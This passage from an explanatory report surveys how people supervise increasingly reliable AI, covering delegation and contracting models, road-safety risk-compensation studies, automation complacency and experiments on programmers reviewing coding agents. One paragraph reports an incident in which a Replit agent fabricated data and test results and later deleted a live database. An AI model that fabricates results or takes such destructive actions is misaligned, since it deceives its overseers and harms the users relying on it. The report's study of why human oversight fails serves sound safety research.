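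In the paper's example, a success is worth 14 units more than a failure to the worker and 26 units more to the institution. Consider a worker who succeeds at 75% of tasks by hand, spends one unit of effort on each, and is poor at spotting AI errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating saves the worker one unit of effort but loses 1.4 units on average through more failures, so the worker does the task by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, the loss shrinks to 0.7 units, so the worker delegates without checking. The success rate then falls from 75% to 70%, which leaves the institution worse off than before the AI improved. Delegating raises this worker's success rate only once the AI passes 75%. Workers who are good at finding AI errors can do better with the AI than without it.

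The paper illustrates the pattern with data on one clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician got all 14 possible findings right in 44.7% of 38 cases when working alone and in 39.5% with AI help, which cut the time taken by about a third. The AI alone scored 36.8%. Under the paper's model, these figures imply that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. One clinician and 38 cases are too few to establish a general effect.

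### The contracting paradox

An employer who can see how carefully reviewers check an AI's work can pay them for being careful, but often the employer sees only whether the final output is right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping a reviewer vigilant then costs more as the AI becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Suppose a careful check finds every error and costs the reviewer $2 worth of effort, and the employer pays a bonus for each correct output. When the AI errs 10% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. When the AI errs 0.1% of the time, the bonus must be at least $2,000, and the employer pays it on almost every task because the output is almost always correct even without a check.

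A worthwhile check can become unaffordable in this way. If an error costs the employer $20,000 and the AI errs 0.5% of the time, a check is worth $100 on average. The check takes only $2 of effort, but the bonus needed to motivate the reviewer to do it is $400, so the employer drops it.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that the paradox holds for every payment rule based only on accuracy. How fast pay must rise as errors become rarer is less certain. If pay is proportional to accuracy, it must grow at least as fast as 1/q, where q is the error rate, so it rises at least a hundredfold when errors fall from 10% to 0.1%. For more complicated rules, the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/q, and for a risk-neutral reviewer it triples over the same range. Both results assume that the employer cannot observe effort or fine the reviewer,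 and that the reviewer checks only for money, so a conscientious professional would need less pay.

Employers may respond by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, putting off adopting better AI, or preferring a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. Not all of these responses mean too much delegation. An earlier paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), describes a similar trade-off, in which an employer weighs the AI's closer agreement with the employer's aims against the need to motivate a person to make an effort to learn.

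Yin and colleagues propose solving this paradox by planting errors in the reviewer's tasks. If 5% of tasks contain a deliberate error and the reviewer earns $40 for each one corrected, a reviewer who checks carefully earns an average of $2 per task, however rarely the AI itself errs. The employer must know the right answers to the planted tasks, and reviewers must be unable to tell them from ordinary ones. The scheme shows that the paradox comes from paying for accuracy, not from human review itself, but only experiments on vigilance can show whether people stay alert even when they are paid to.

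### Taking back control after errors cluster

A supervisor who cannot check every action can let an AI agent work alone and step in when errors start to accumulate. Yan and colleagues model this choice. In their model, errors occur at a baseline rate, and each error adds to the rate of further errors by an amount that fades with time. For example, a coding agent might misread a test, edit the wrong file and then rely on the result. Checking reduces the amount that each past error adds.

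Yan and colleagues trained a program to act as the supervisor in a simulation. It chooses how much to check and how urgently to take over or hand back control, weighing progress on the project against risk, the cost of human work and a fee for each handover. In an example run, it became more likely to take over after errors, then checked less and became more likely to hand back control during quiet periods. It scored better than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout.

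How long the person should stay in charge depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began with the AI in control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time with clustering at half its standard strength, 46.4% at standard strength and 73.6% at one and a half times standard strength. Labour costs mattered about as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard value cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. Higher handover fees tended to keep control with whoever had it first, so a firm that starts with the AI in charge may leave it there partly because switching is expensive.

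These results come from a simulation in which the supervisor sees every error immediately and checking is known to work. Yan and colleagues note that if detection were slow, errors could accumulate before the supervisor took over. Their model also keeps the severity of errors fixed, so it suits a series of small mistakes better than a single disaster. The Replit agent that deleted a live database had earlier fabricated data and test results, which could have prompted a human to take over. Yan and colleagues say that critical incidents may still need an immediate override, which their model does not include.

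### When losses are unknown or fall on other people

Most of these models assume that the person who decides how much to check knows what an error costs, and several assume that this person bears the cost. Either assumption can be wrong. In Lijo's model, checking time depends on q × (c − R), the error rate times the extra cost of a missed error, so underestimating either factor tenfold has the same effect on checking. The cost may be harder to learn than the error rate when losses have a heavy tail. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the benefit of a better AI likewise depends on how workers misjudge its capability. If people misjudge costs or don't bear them, the conclusion that overconfident people check too little still holds, but escaped errors no longer stay at the optimal level.

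Now suppose the worker knows that the loss from an escaped error is 600 minutes but bears only a tenth of it, or 60 minutes. Checking is worth the worker's time only if the error rate is above 5/50, or 10%. If the AI errs 9% of the time, the worker checks nothing, and the loss from escaped errors averages 54 minutes per draft, of which the worker bears 5.4. A worker who bore the full loss would check for about 12 minutes and reduce the average loss from escaped errors to about 5 minutes per draft.

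If the worker always bears a tenth of the loss from an error, higher stakes still lead to more checking, and the loss per draft levels off at about 50 minutes. In practice, private losses often have a ceiling, such as an employee's job or a company's capital. If the worker's own loss stays at 60 minutes while the total loss from an error rises to 6,000, the worker still checks nothing, and the loss per draft rises tenfold, to 540 minutes. Damage can then grow even as errors become rarer, because the stakes rise and nobody has a reason to check more.

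Catalini and colleagues' prediction of widespread unverified deployment also depends on who bears the losses from failures. In their model, a firm's verification budget rises with its share of those losses and with the number of agents it uses, and it collapses when the firm bears almost none of them. They expect firms to keep paying for expert review in health care, financial services and defence, where failure is expensive for the firm itself. Legal remedies can create the same incentive in other industries. Asking firms to keep people in charge is less promising because, as MIT Sloan reports, Catalini thinks limits that restrict AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to survive competition.

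The contracting paradox gets worse when the employer bears little of the loss, because even a cheap check isn't worth buying. An employer can plant errors to measure what share of errors reviewers catch, even when nobody knows the AI's true error rate. But an employer whose customers bear the losses has little reason to do so.

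## Studies of risk compensation on the road and elsewhere

Most research on risk compensation, the tendency to give back safety gains by taking more risk, concerns road traffic, where researchers can count deaths and date the arrival of each safety measure. Suppose engineers expect a new device to prevent 100 deaths a year if drivers behave as before. If it prevents only 70, drivers have offset 30% of the gain. If it prevents none, the offset is 100%, and if deaths rise, it is above 100%. In a book chapter on the website Science Serving Society, the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans expresses this as a number that is 0 when nobody changes their behaviour and −1 when the measure has no effect. He found published results outside the range from −1 to 0. When people respond to more reliable AI by handing it more decisions, the total damage from its mistakes rises only if the offset is above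 100%.

### Peltzman's study of US car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s the US government required carmakers to fit seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been 20% higher without such devices. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman tested this by fitting a statistical model to national death rates from 1947 to 1965, using variables such as income, driving speed, alcohol consumption and the share of young drivers. He then projected what the death rate would have been from 1966 to 1972 without the rules, and the actual rate was about the same. His most confident conclusion, quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023), was that regulation "has not affected the highway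 death rate".

Peltzman proposed that drivers with safer cars trade some of the safety for "driving intensity", for example by driving faster. Economists now call such an offset the Peltzman effect. His national figures suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians had died, although his comparison between states did not show this pattern. In his monograph of the same year, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, he was more cautious about behaviour, describing the evidence as broadly consistent with "some increase in driver risk-taking".

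The method depends heavily on the projection. If the model's forecast was 15% too low, a real 15% fall in deaths would have looked like no change. National totals also mix new cars with older ones that lacked the devices. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Robertson (1977) pointed out that other researchers had found that belts and the required designs substantially reduced occupant deaths. Robertson's later study, *Automobile Safety Regulations and Death Reductions in the United States* (1981), used data on 236,000 individual vehicles in fatal crashes between 1975 and 1978, adjusting for their type and age. Cars that met the federal standards had far fewer occupant deaths per mile. They were also in somewhat fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists, whereas Peltzman's explanation implies more. Robertson estimated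 that there were about 37,000 fewer deaths in total.

### Risk homeostasis and the Munich taxis

The psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in 1982. It holds that each person has a target level of risk, set by the expected benefits and costs of risky and safe behaviour. People compare the risk they perceive with this target and adjust their behaviour, much as a thermostat adjusts the heating. The theory therefore predicts that a safety device will have no lasting effect on accidents unless it changes the target. Risk compensation doesn't require this mechanism. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* describes compensation as a change in behaviour that works against a protective measure, and homeostasis as one proposed mental mechanism behind it.

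Wilde cited Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. According to the encyclopedia article *Risk homeostasis*, the death rate fell markedly for 18 months and then returned to its earlier trend. Wilde took this to mean that drivers were more careful until the new arrangement felt normal. Temporary speed limits and heavy publicity may explain part of the fall.

*Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes a trial in Munich that tested the theory more directly. The researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and studied acceleration, behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. Wilde reports that there were 747 accidents, and that cabs with anti-lock brakes had a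 slightly higher accident rate, though the difference was not statistically significant. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways drivers compensated, including being inattentive because they felt safer and overestimating how safe they were in certain conditions.

This trial is the best evidence for a full offset, because random assignment meant that riskier drivers could not choose the better brakes. But it covered only one fleet of professional drivers, who can earn more by saving time. If the accidents divided about evenly between the two groups, chance alone could have moved the ratio of their accident rates by about 15% either way, so the trial could have missed a small benefit. Research on ordinary drivers is mixed. A 2004 study from Monash University in Australia found that anti-lock brakes reduced the risk of crashes between vehicles by 18% but raised the risk of running off the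 road by 35%.

### Seat-belt laws

Seat belts allow a cleaner test because they protect people inside the car but not pedestrians or cyclists. If belts make drivers careless, deaths outside the car should rise. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), looked for such a rise in data from all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They had figures on how many people wore belts, and states passed their laws in different years.

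Cohen and Einav compared each state with itself over time, using only the changes in belt use that seat-belt laws had caused. They found that a 10% rise in belt use cut occupant deaths by about 1.3% and had no significant effect on deaths outside cars. A simple comparison between places had seemed to support Peltzman, because those with more belt use had more deaths both inside and outside cars, but people may buckle up because their roads are dangerous. Comparing heavy and light users of AI safeguards could mislead in the same way, because organisations may add safeguards where the work is riskiest.

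Their figures also limit how large the offset could be. At the top of the 95% confidence interval, a 10% rise in belt use would increase deaths outside cars by about 2%. With roughly 5,000 such deaths a year and 35,000 inside cars, that rise in belt use would mean about 100 more deaths outside cars and 465 fewer inside them, an offset of about a fifth. In one version of the analysis, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with about 9% more deaths outside cars, an unexplained result that disappeared in another version.

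Careless driving could also kill people inside cars, but the 465 already accounts for any such deaths. Cohen and Einav estimated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, well below the government's estimate of 5,536. If riskier driving explained the whole gap, the offset would be 46% to 73%. Cohen and Einav instead attribute the gap to the government's figure for belt use, which came from drivers in fatal crashes rather than observation of ordinary traffic. An offset estimate therefore depends on correctly estimating what would have happened without any change in behaviour.

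Later work supports the main finding. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, lists it as a successful replication and reports that the stricter laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%.

### How large offsets usually are

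Most offsets seem to be partial, and some are too small to detect. The face-mask study found that people stood closer to someone in a mask, but that the compensation was "at best partial". Some estimates exceed 100%. *Offsetting Behavior in the Workplace* (Klick and Stratmann, 2003) found that more safety inspections led to higher death rates in major US industries in the 1990s. Inspectors tend to visit the most dangerous workplaces, which could produce this pattern by itself, so the result depends on how well the statistical method removed that bias. *Risk homeostasis theory* (Hoyes et al.) found overcompensation on specific driver behaviours in a driving simulator, which is weaker evidence than a count of real accidents.

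These studies suggest that a forecast of an AI upgrade's benefits will be too high if it assumes that users won't change their behavior. They don't support a general rule that safety improvements backfire.

### When people compensate

The injury-prevention researcher James Hedlund argued in *Risky Business*, a lecture published in 2000, that people are likely to "use up" the added safety from a measure if they notice the measure, are affected by it, and have both a reason and the freedom to change their behaviour.

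*Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* observes that drivers notice better brakes and may speed up, but that shatterproof windscreens don't have this effect. Users of an AI agent notice within days when it makes fewer errors. They are much less likely to notice an automatic backup or a filter that silently blocks dangerous commands, so these protections should lose less of their benefit to riskier use.

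Greater reliability also benefits many users directly, such as a programmer who spends less time on repairs when an assistant makes fewer errors. A benefits clerk may notice little difference, because the errors harmed claimants. Feeling protected may be enough to change behaviour. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) gave people an eye tracker mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. The helmet group took more risks in a laboratory task, even though the helmet offered no protection in that task. A reassuring label on an AI product could conceivably lead users to take more risks too.

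Workers have a strong reason to check less, because checking takes time. In Lijo's model, even a fully rational worker checks less as errors become rarer.

Of the factors that affect risk compensation, the freedom to compensate varies most. A programmer can often let an agent run commands without approval by changing one setting, while a hospital pharmacist may need a colleague's signature whatever the software recommends. Such a rule limits what the pharmacist can do, but it removes only part of the freedom to compensate because the colleague can still sign without reading carefully.

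Given these conditions, the programmer should compensate more than the pharmacist. This prediction comes from research on physical injuries and still needs to be tested on users of AI.

### Drivers who supervise partial automation

Partial driving automation steers the car, controls its speed and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The driver's role is the closest everyday parallel to supervising an AI agent, because in both the person's main remaining job is to catch the machine's failures.

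*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US car insurers fund, examined police-reported crashes per mile in 17 states. BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes on motorways than BMWs that only corrected the steering when the car drifted out of its lane. Nissans with partial automation had fewer crashes, but they also had fewer on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less, where drivers rarely use the system, so something else about the cars or their buyers may explain the difference. Cicchino found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cuts the risk of rear-end crashes by up to 50%. It doesn't intervene during normal driving, so drivers have less reason to compensate by driving less carefully.

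IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies, each a month long, conducted with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the first, 29 people driving a Volvo ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with the automation on than off. Two of the three groups of drivers became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

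In the second study, 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings. At the time, Autopilot monitored attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalations to stronger warnings fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to put enough force on the wheel to prevent escalation. Around each reminder, they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A manager who saw only the drop in escalations would have wrongly concluded that supervision was improving.

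Part of the problem is that users misjudge what the system can do. In IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022), 53% of regular users of General Motors' system, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's system said they were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving. The gap suggests that design matters, though users of different systems may also differ in other ways. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* reports that only one system's safeguards against misuse were rated "acceptable" or better.

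In 2026, Jessica Jermakian, a senior vice president at IIHS, said that the institute's data still showed no benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring, according to 32cars.ru's *IIHS verdict*. In July, Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reported that survey respondents ranked misuse of these systems and distraction by in-car features as greater risks than mechanical problems, but the survey recorded opinions about risk, not crashes.

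These results don't show a full offset. Partial automation may simply add little protection beyond emergency braking, so drivers would have little safety gain to offset. Cicchino also did not know whether the automation was on when each car crashed. Distraction rose in the behavioural studies, but the crash data show no clear increase in crashes, which a more than full offset would require. Poor records could hide part of the effect, since IIHS found in August 2026 that police reports usually omit drivers' phone use. The results also aren't evidence against automation in general. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger found in *Rise of the machines* (2026) that Waymo's cars, which need no supervising driver, had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers.

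### Where the comparison with driving holds and fails

Handing decisions to AI most closely resembles risk compensation on the road when people bear the consequences of their own mistakes. A programmer who stops reading an AI agent's commands saves time but risks losing the day's work, much as a driver who speeds up saves time but risks a crash.

Drivers share the danger they create, which gives them a reason to stop compensating at some point. An organisation that deploys AI often bears much less of the risk. A benefits office, for example, is not endangered when it wrongly cuts off a claimant's payments. Traynor, in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, notes that studies disagree about whether compensating behaviour increases the harm to other people. When nearly all the harm falls on others, road studies may underestimate how much of a safety gain is lost to compensation.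 Responsibility can also fall on people who didn't choose the system. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that many current approaches to AI safety shift responsibility to front-line developers and end users.

Roads also limit how much people can compensate for added safety. A driver with better brakes might go 10% faster, but fear discourages going much faster than that. Someone who gives an AI agent access to a live database can raise the stakes a thousandfold in a minute without feeling any fear. Road studies usually find that riskier driving offsets only part of a safety improvement, and this finding may therefore not apply to AI systems.

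However, people often improve a tool so that they can hand more work to it. The researcher Melman, whose simulator experiments were reported in the Delft University magazine Delta, describes extra speed as "consumption of the offered safety". Drivers benefit from arriving sooner, as hospitals do from processing more scans. In Cohen and Einav's data, annual US road deaths stayed roughly constant from 1983 to 1997 while deaths per mile fell, because people were driving more. Few would count all of that extra travel as an offset to the safety gains.

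### Cheap rollback and careless agents

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, apply risk compensation to developers of AI agents. They consider rollback, where software automatically undoes an agent's action, for example by cancelling a pending payment. Users dislike constant requests for confirmation, so if mistakes are very easy to undo, developers may let an agent act when it is less certain of what the user wants. The developer gets a smoother product, while other people pay for the computing and bear the added risk.

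Some actions cannot be undone. In the paper's main example, an agent pays a deposit to reserve a flat. The letting agency's software then requests excessive personal data, and a security monitor halts the process, so the user loses the deposit. Bhatia and Neuman still favour rollback, but they want every use of it to be permanently noted on the agent's record, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses.

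Whether carelessness cancels the benefit of rollback depends on how much it increases irreversible errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its actions. Of these mistakes, 99% cost $100 each to repair, and the other 1% are irreversible and cost $10,000 each. The average loss is $1.99 per action. Rollback that cuts the repair cost to $1 lowers the average loss to $1.01. If the developer then relaxes the agent's checks and both kinds of mistake become twice as frequent, the loss rises to $2.02, slightly more than it was without rollback. If the total number of mistakes doubles but the extra ones are all reversible, the loss is only about $1.02.

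Bhatia and Neuman call the effect a hypothesis and say that nobody has measured it. A company could measure it with a trial like the one in Munich, giving rollback to a randomly chosen half of its development teams and comparing how often each half's agents make irreversible mistakes.

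## Experiments on how people supervise systems that rarely fail

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with keeping a person in charge of a machine that does most of the work. As the machine takes over more of the task, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when the machine fails. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the same problem applies to people who supervise AI agents. Unlike the contracting paradox, which concerns reviewers who lack a financial reason to check, Bainbridge's problem can affect even a supervisor who is trying to do the job well.

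### Complacency in a flight simulator

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that automation complacency makes supervisors miss failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel, and looked for system malfunctions missed by an automatic routine that monitored for them. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

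After about 20 minutes, people supervising an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people supervising one whose reliability varied. Some of the constant routines performed poorly, so consistency seems to encourage complacency even when reliability is low.

When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures efficiently however reliable the routine was. Complacency therefore seems to depend on other work competing for attention. A programmer who starts an agent on one job and then turns to another should be at greater risk than a safety driver whose only task is to watch, although the drivers in the IIHS studies soon found other things to do.

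### The low-prevalence effect

Checking an AI system's output is partly a search for rare targets. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target and varied how often one was present. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Even so, people miss fewer targets in total at the lower rate. In 1,000 images, they miss 35 of 500 targets at the higher rate and 3 of 10 at the lower rate. If reviewers of an AI system behaved the same way, a fiftyfold fall in its errors would still cut uncaught errors about twelvefold. Total damage would rise only if the number of decisions multiplied by the average stakes grew by more than that.

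Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell a target from everything else, did not change reliably. But their criterion, which is how much evidence they require before reporting a target, rose, so they were much more willing to answer "absent". Professional radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices.

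Laboratory experiments may overstate this shift. It was larger when researchers told participants after every trial whether they had been right, and reviewers in ordinary jobs rarely get such feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished.

Inattention may matter as well. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 members of the public to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, shorter shifts might help, but if the main problem is reviewers' criterion for reporting an error, reviewers need to expect errors more often.

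The effect also occurs in real clinics. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, so that half the cases they saw were cancers, and missed a much smaller share. Prevalence was not the only difference, since the second reading was plainly a test, but few experiments come as close to ordinary supervision.

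Data from a baggage-screening game suggest that how often each kind of target appears affects detection too. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer of a coding agent may likewise learn to spot its usual mistakes and still approve the one command in ten thousand that deletes the backups. When the rarest errors do the most damage, a reviewer's overall detection rate overstates how much damage the review prevents.

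### Following wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a person to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or to act on a wrong recommendation. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested the second kind of error by asking 27 radiologists to assign standard cancer-risk categories to 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%, so experience reduced the bias but did not remove it.

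Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* examines whether better advice makes people check less. It begins with a model in which reviewers, like the worker in Lijo's model, stop checking once they think the AI is unlikely enough to be wrong. In this model, a somewhat better AI can lead to worse decisions.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each. They had to pick candidates with good mathematical ability, which Dell'Acqua could check against scores from an international skills survey. He randomly assigned recruiters to no AI, a weaker AI, a better AI or a perfect one, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The table shows statistically adjusted results for the other 32, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

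| AI assistance | AI's own accuracy | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 75.4% | 30 |
| Better | 85% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 84.8% | 19 |

The experiment is weak evidence that better AI makes reviewers perform worse, though people often cite it as proof. The one-point gap in accuracy between recruiters using the weaker AI and those using the better AI could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted recruiters' confidence, those with the weaker AI did better, but the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The evidence is much clearer that recruiters spent longer on each application with the weaker AI. Those with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so they had not stopped working, and the weaker AI seems to have prompted extra effort.

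Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, adds that the instructions said one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording rather than to the systems' accuracy.

### When people trust a system too little

Collins also takes the same results as a reason to remove people from simple prediction tasks like this one. The better AI was right 85% of the time, but recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Even recruiters who knew that their AI was right in more than 99% of cases rejected its advice about 15% of the time. Collins notes that studies commonly find that a person with a good algorithm does better than the person alone but not better than the algorithm alone.

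This reluctance resembles algorithm aversion, a term that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey introduced in 2015. In their experiments, people decided whether to stake their earnings on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, some of them wrong, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. In a 2018 follow-up, people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

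In Dell'Acqua's model, distrust can only improve decisions, because a supervisor who makes an effort always finds the right answer. He acknowledges that this excludes cases where the AI is more accurate than an overconfident person. His recruiters were such a case, since they were right only 72% of the time without AI. Distrust is useful when the supervisor can find errors that the system cannot. Otherwise it adds errors, and requiring human approval may then increase expected loss.

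### Programmers supervising coding agents

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The users said they checked important work more carefully, and checked less when they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well. Under Lijo's model of checking, people should do roughly this, as long as they judge the stakes and the error rate correctly. But some users realised only afterwards, often when something went wrong, that they had stopped paying attention.

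The researchers then asked 36 people who could program in Python to complete six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a fault that automatic checks exposed, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault that passed the checks. In one task with a silent fault, the code kept a running total of a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this fault, but entering a charge and an equal refund would.

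Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent faults. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check, but often they reran an existing example or asked the agent to review its own work. In 35 cases their tests produced evidence of the fault, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the fault in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A log of a reviewer opening files and running tests is therefore weak evidence of effective supervision, and the reviewer's confidence is little better. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent faults, compared with 17% for beginners, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

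Four of the six solutions were faulty, so the rarity of errors cannot explain these results. Supervisors of a more reliable agent would have the same difficulty recognising a fault, and the low-prevalence effect would add to it. However, one participant said that the tasks felt unimportant and that serious work would get more checking.

In the same study, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct solution came between the two. The second figure comes from just six people, so the drop may not replicate. If it does, supervisors respond mainly to the latest result they can see, and a single success can restore their trust in an agent.

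The experiments suggest that people trust a system too much when its errors give no visible sign, its record looks steady and they have other work to do, and too little when they have seen it make a mistake and feel confident in their own judgement. In Dell'Acqua's data, the perfect AI raised the accuracy of less experienced recruiters by 17 percentage points but that of experienced ones by only 11. An organisation could therefore abandon a good system after one embarrassing error while continuing to use a worse one whose errors nobody notices. Better automatic checks may also encourage complacency if they remove most of the visible errors and leave the hidden ones.

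### Remedies that researchers have tested

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that both problems affect experts. Working in teams does not prevent automation bias either.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets, including pairing two searchers and forcing slower responses. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that worked was inserting short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. Searchers then found more rare targets but also raised more false alarms. In an office that reviews AI decisions, false alarms create extra work and might lead reviewers to reverse correct decisions.

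Planting known targets throughout the task is a milder version of the same idea, and resembles the planted errors that Yin and colleagues propose as a basis for reviewers' pay. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that planted targets reduced misses, but the benefit depended on how often people had seen each target. An employer who plants wrong invoice totals may therefore make reviewers better at catching wrong totals but no better at catching payments to the wrong account.

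Incentives and feedback can help too. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying more for some targets than for others improved detection of rare ones, although prevalence still affected performance more than reward did. Misleading people about how many targets they have missed also makes them more willing to report one. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography task in which such feedback made people too willing to report cancer. An employer using this method would also have to keep deceiving its staff.

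Honest feedback may work better in some jobs. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after three tasks, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Participants chose better tests and understood the results more often, although they did not check more frequently. Practice could explain some of this gain, because the study had no comparison group without feedback.

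Other remedies change the system itself. Dissanayake and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong advice when the design made them think about a problem before or while receiving the AI's help. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, the researcher Alex Moehring says people fail to allow for the overlap between their own information and the AI's. If a doctor and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is not independent confirmation. Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information the person is not already using. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps and rotating supervisors before they tire. Both fit the research on attention but still need trials with people who supervise agents.

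### Months of real use

Most of these experiments lasted a few hours at most, so researchers had to make errors frequent enough to count. If an AI system errs once in 1,000 decisions and a reviewer can check 96 a day, the reviewer would encounter about ten errors in 104 working days, too few to measure that person's detection rate with any precision. Laboratory studies therefore use error rates far above those at which firms consider dropping the reviewer, and conclusions about lower rates are largely extrapolated.

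Short studies also cannot measure the slow loss of skill that worried Bainbridge. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that people who rely on AI for long periods think less critically and lose practice, and they describe "approval fatigue", in which users of agents stop paying attention to the requests they approve. A volunteer who tries a new agent in a laboratory has no time to develop either problem, or to learn which of the agent's errors matter, as a good supervisor might after six months. Volunteers also know that someone is watching and that little depends on the outcome, and these two facts probably affect their behaviour in opposite ways.

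The nine-month mammography study shows how to measure supervision in ordinary work. A software company could similarly insert occasional harmful commands into an agent's requests, with a safeguard to stop them from running, and count how many of these commands its programmers approve. Records of how often users switch on automatic approval would show whether they were still reading the requests.

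## Measurements of agent reliability and of the autonomy users grant

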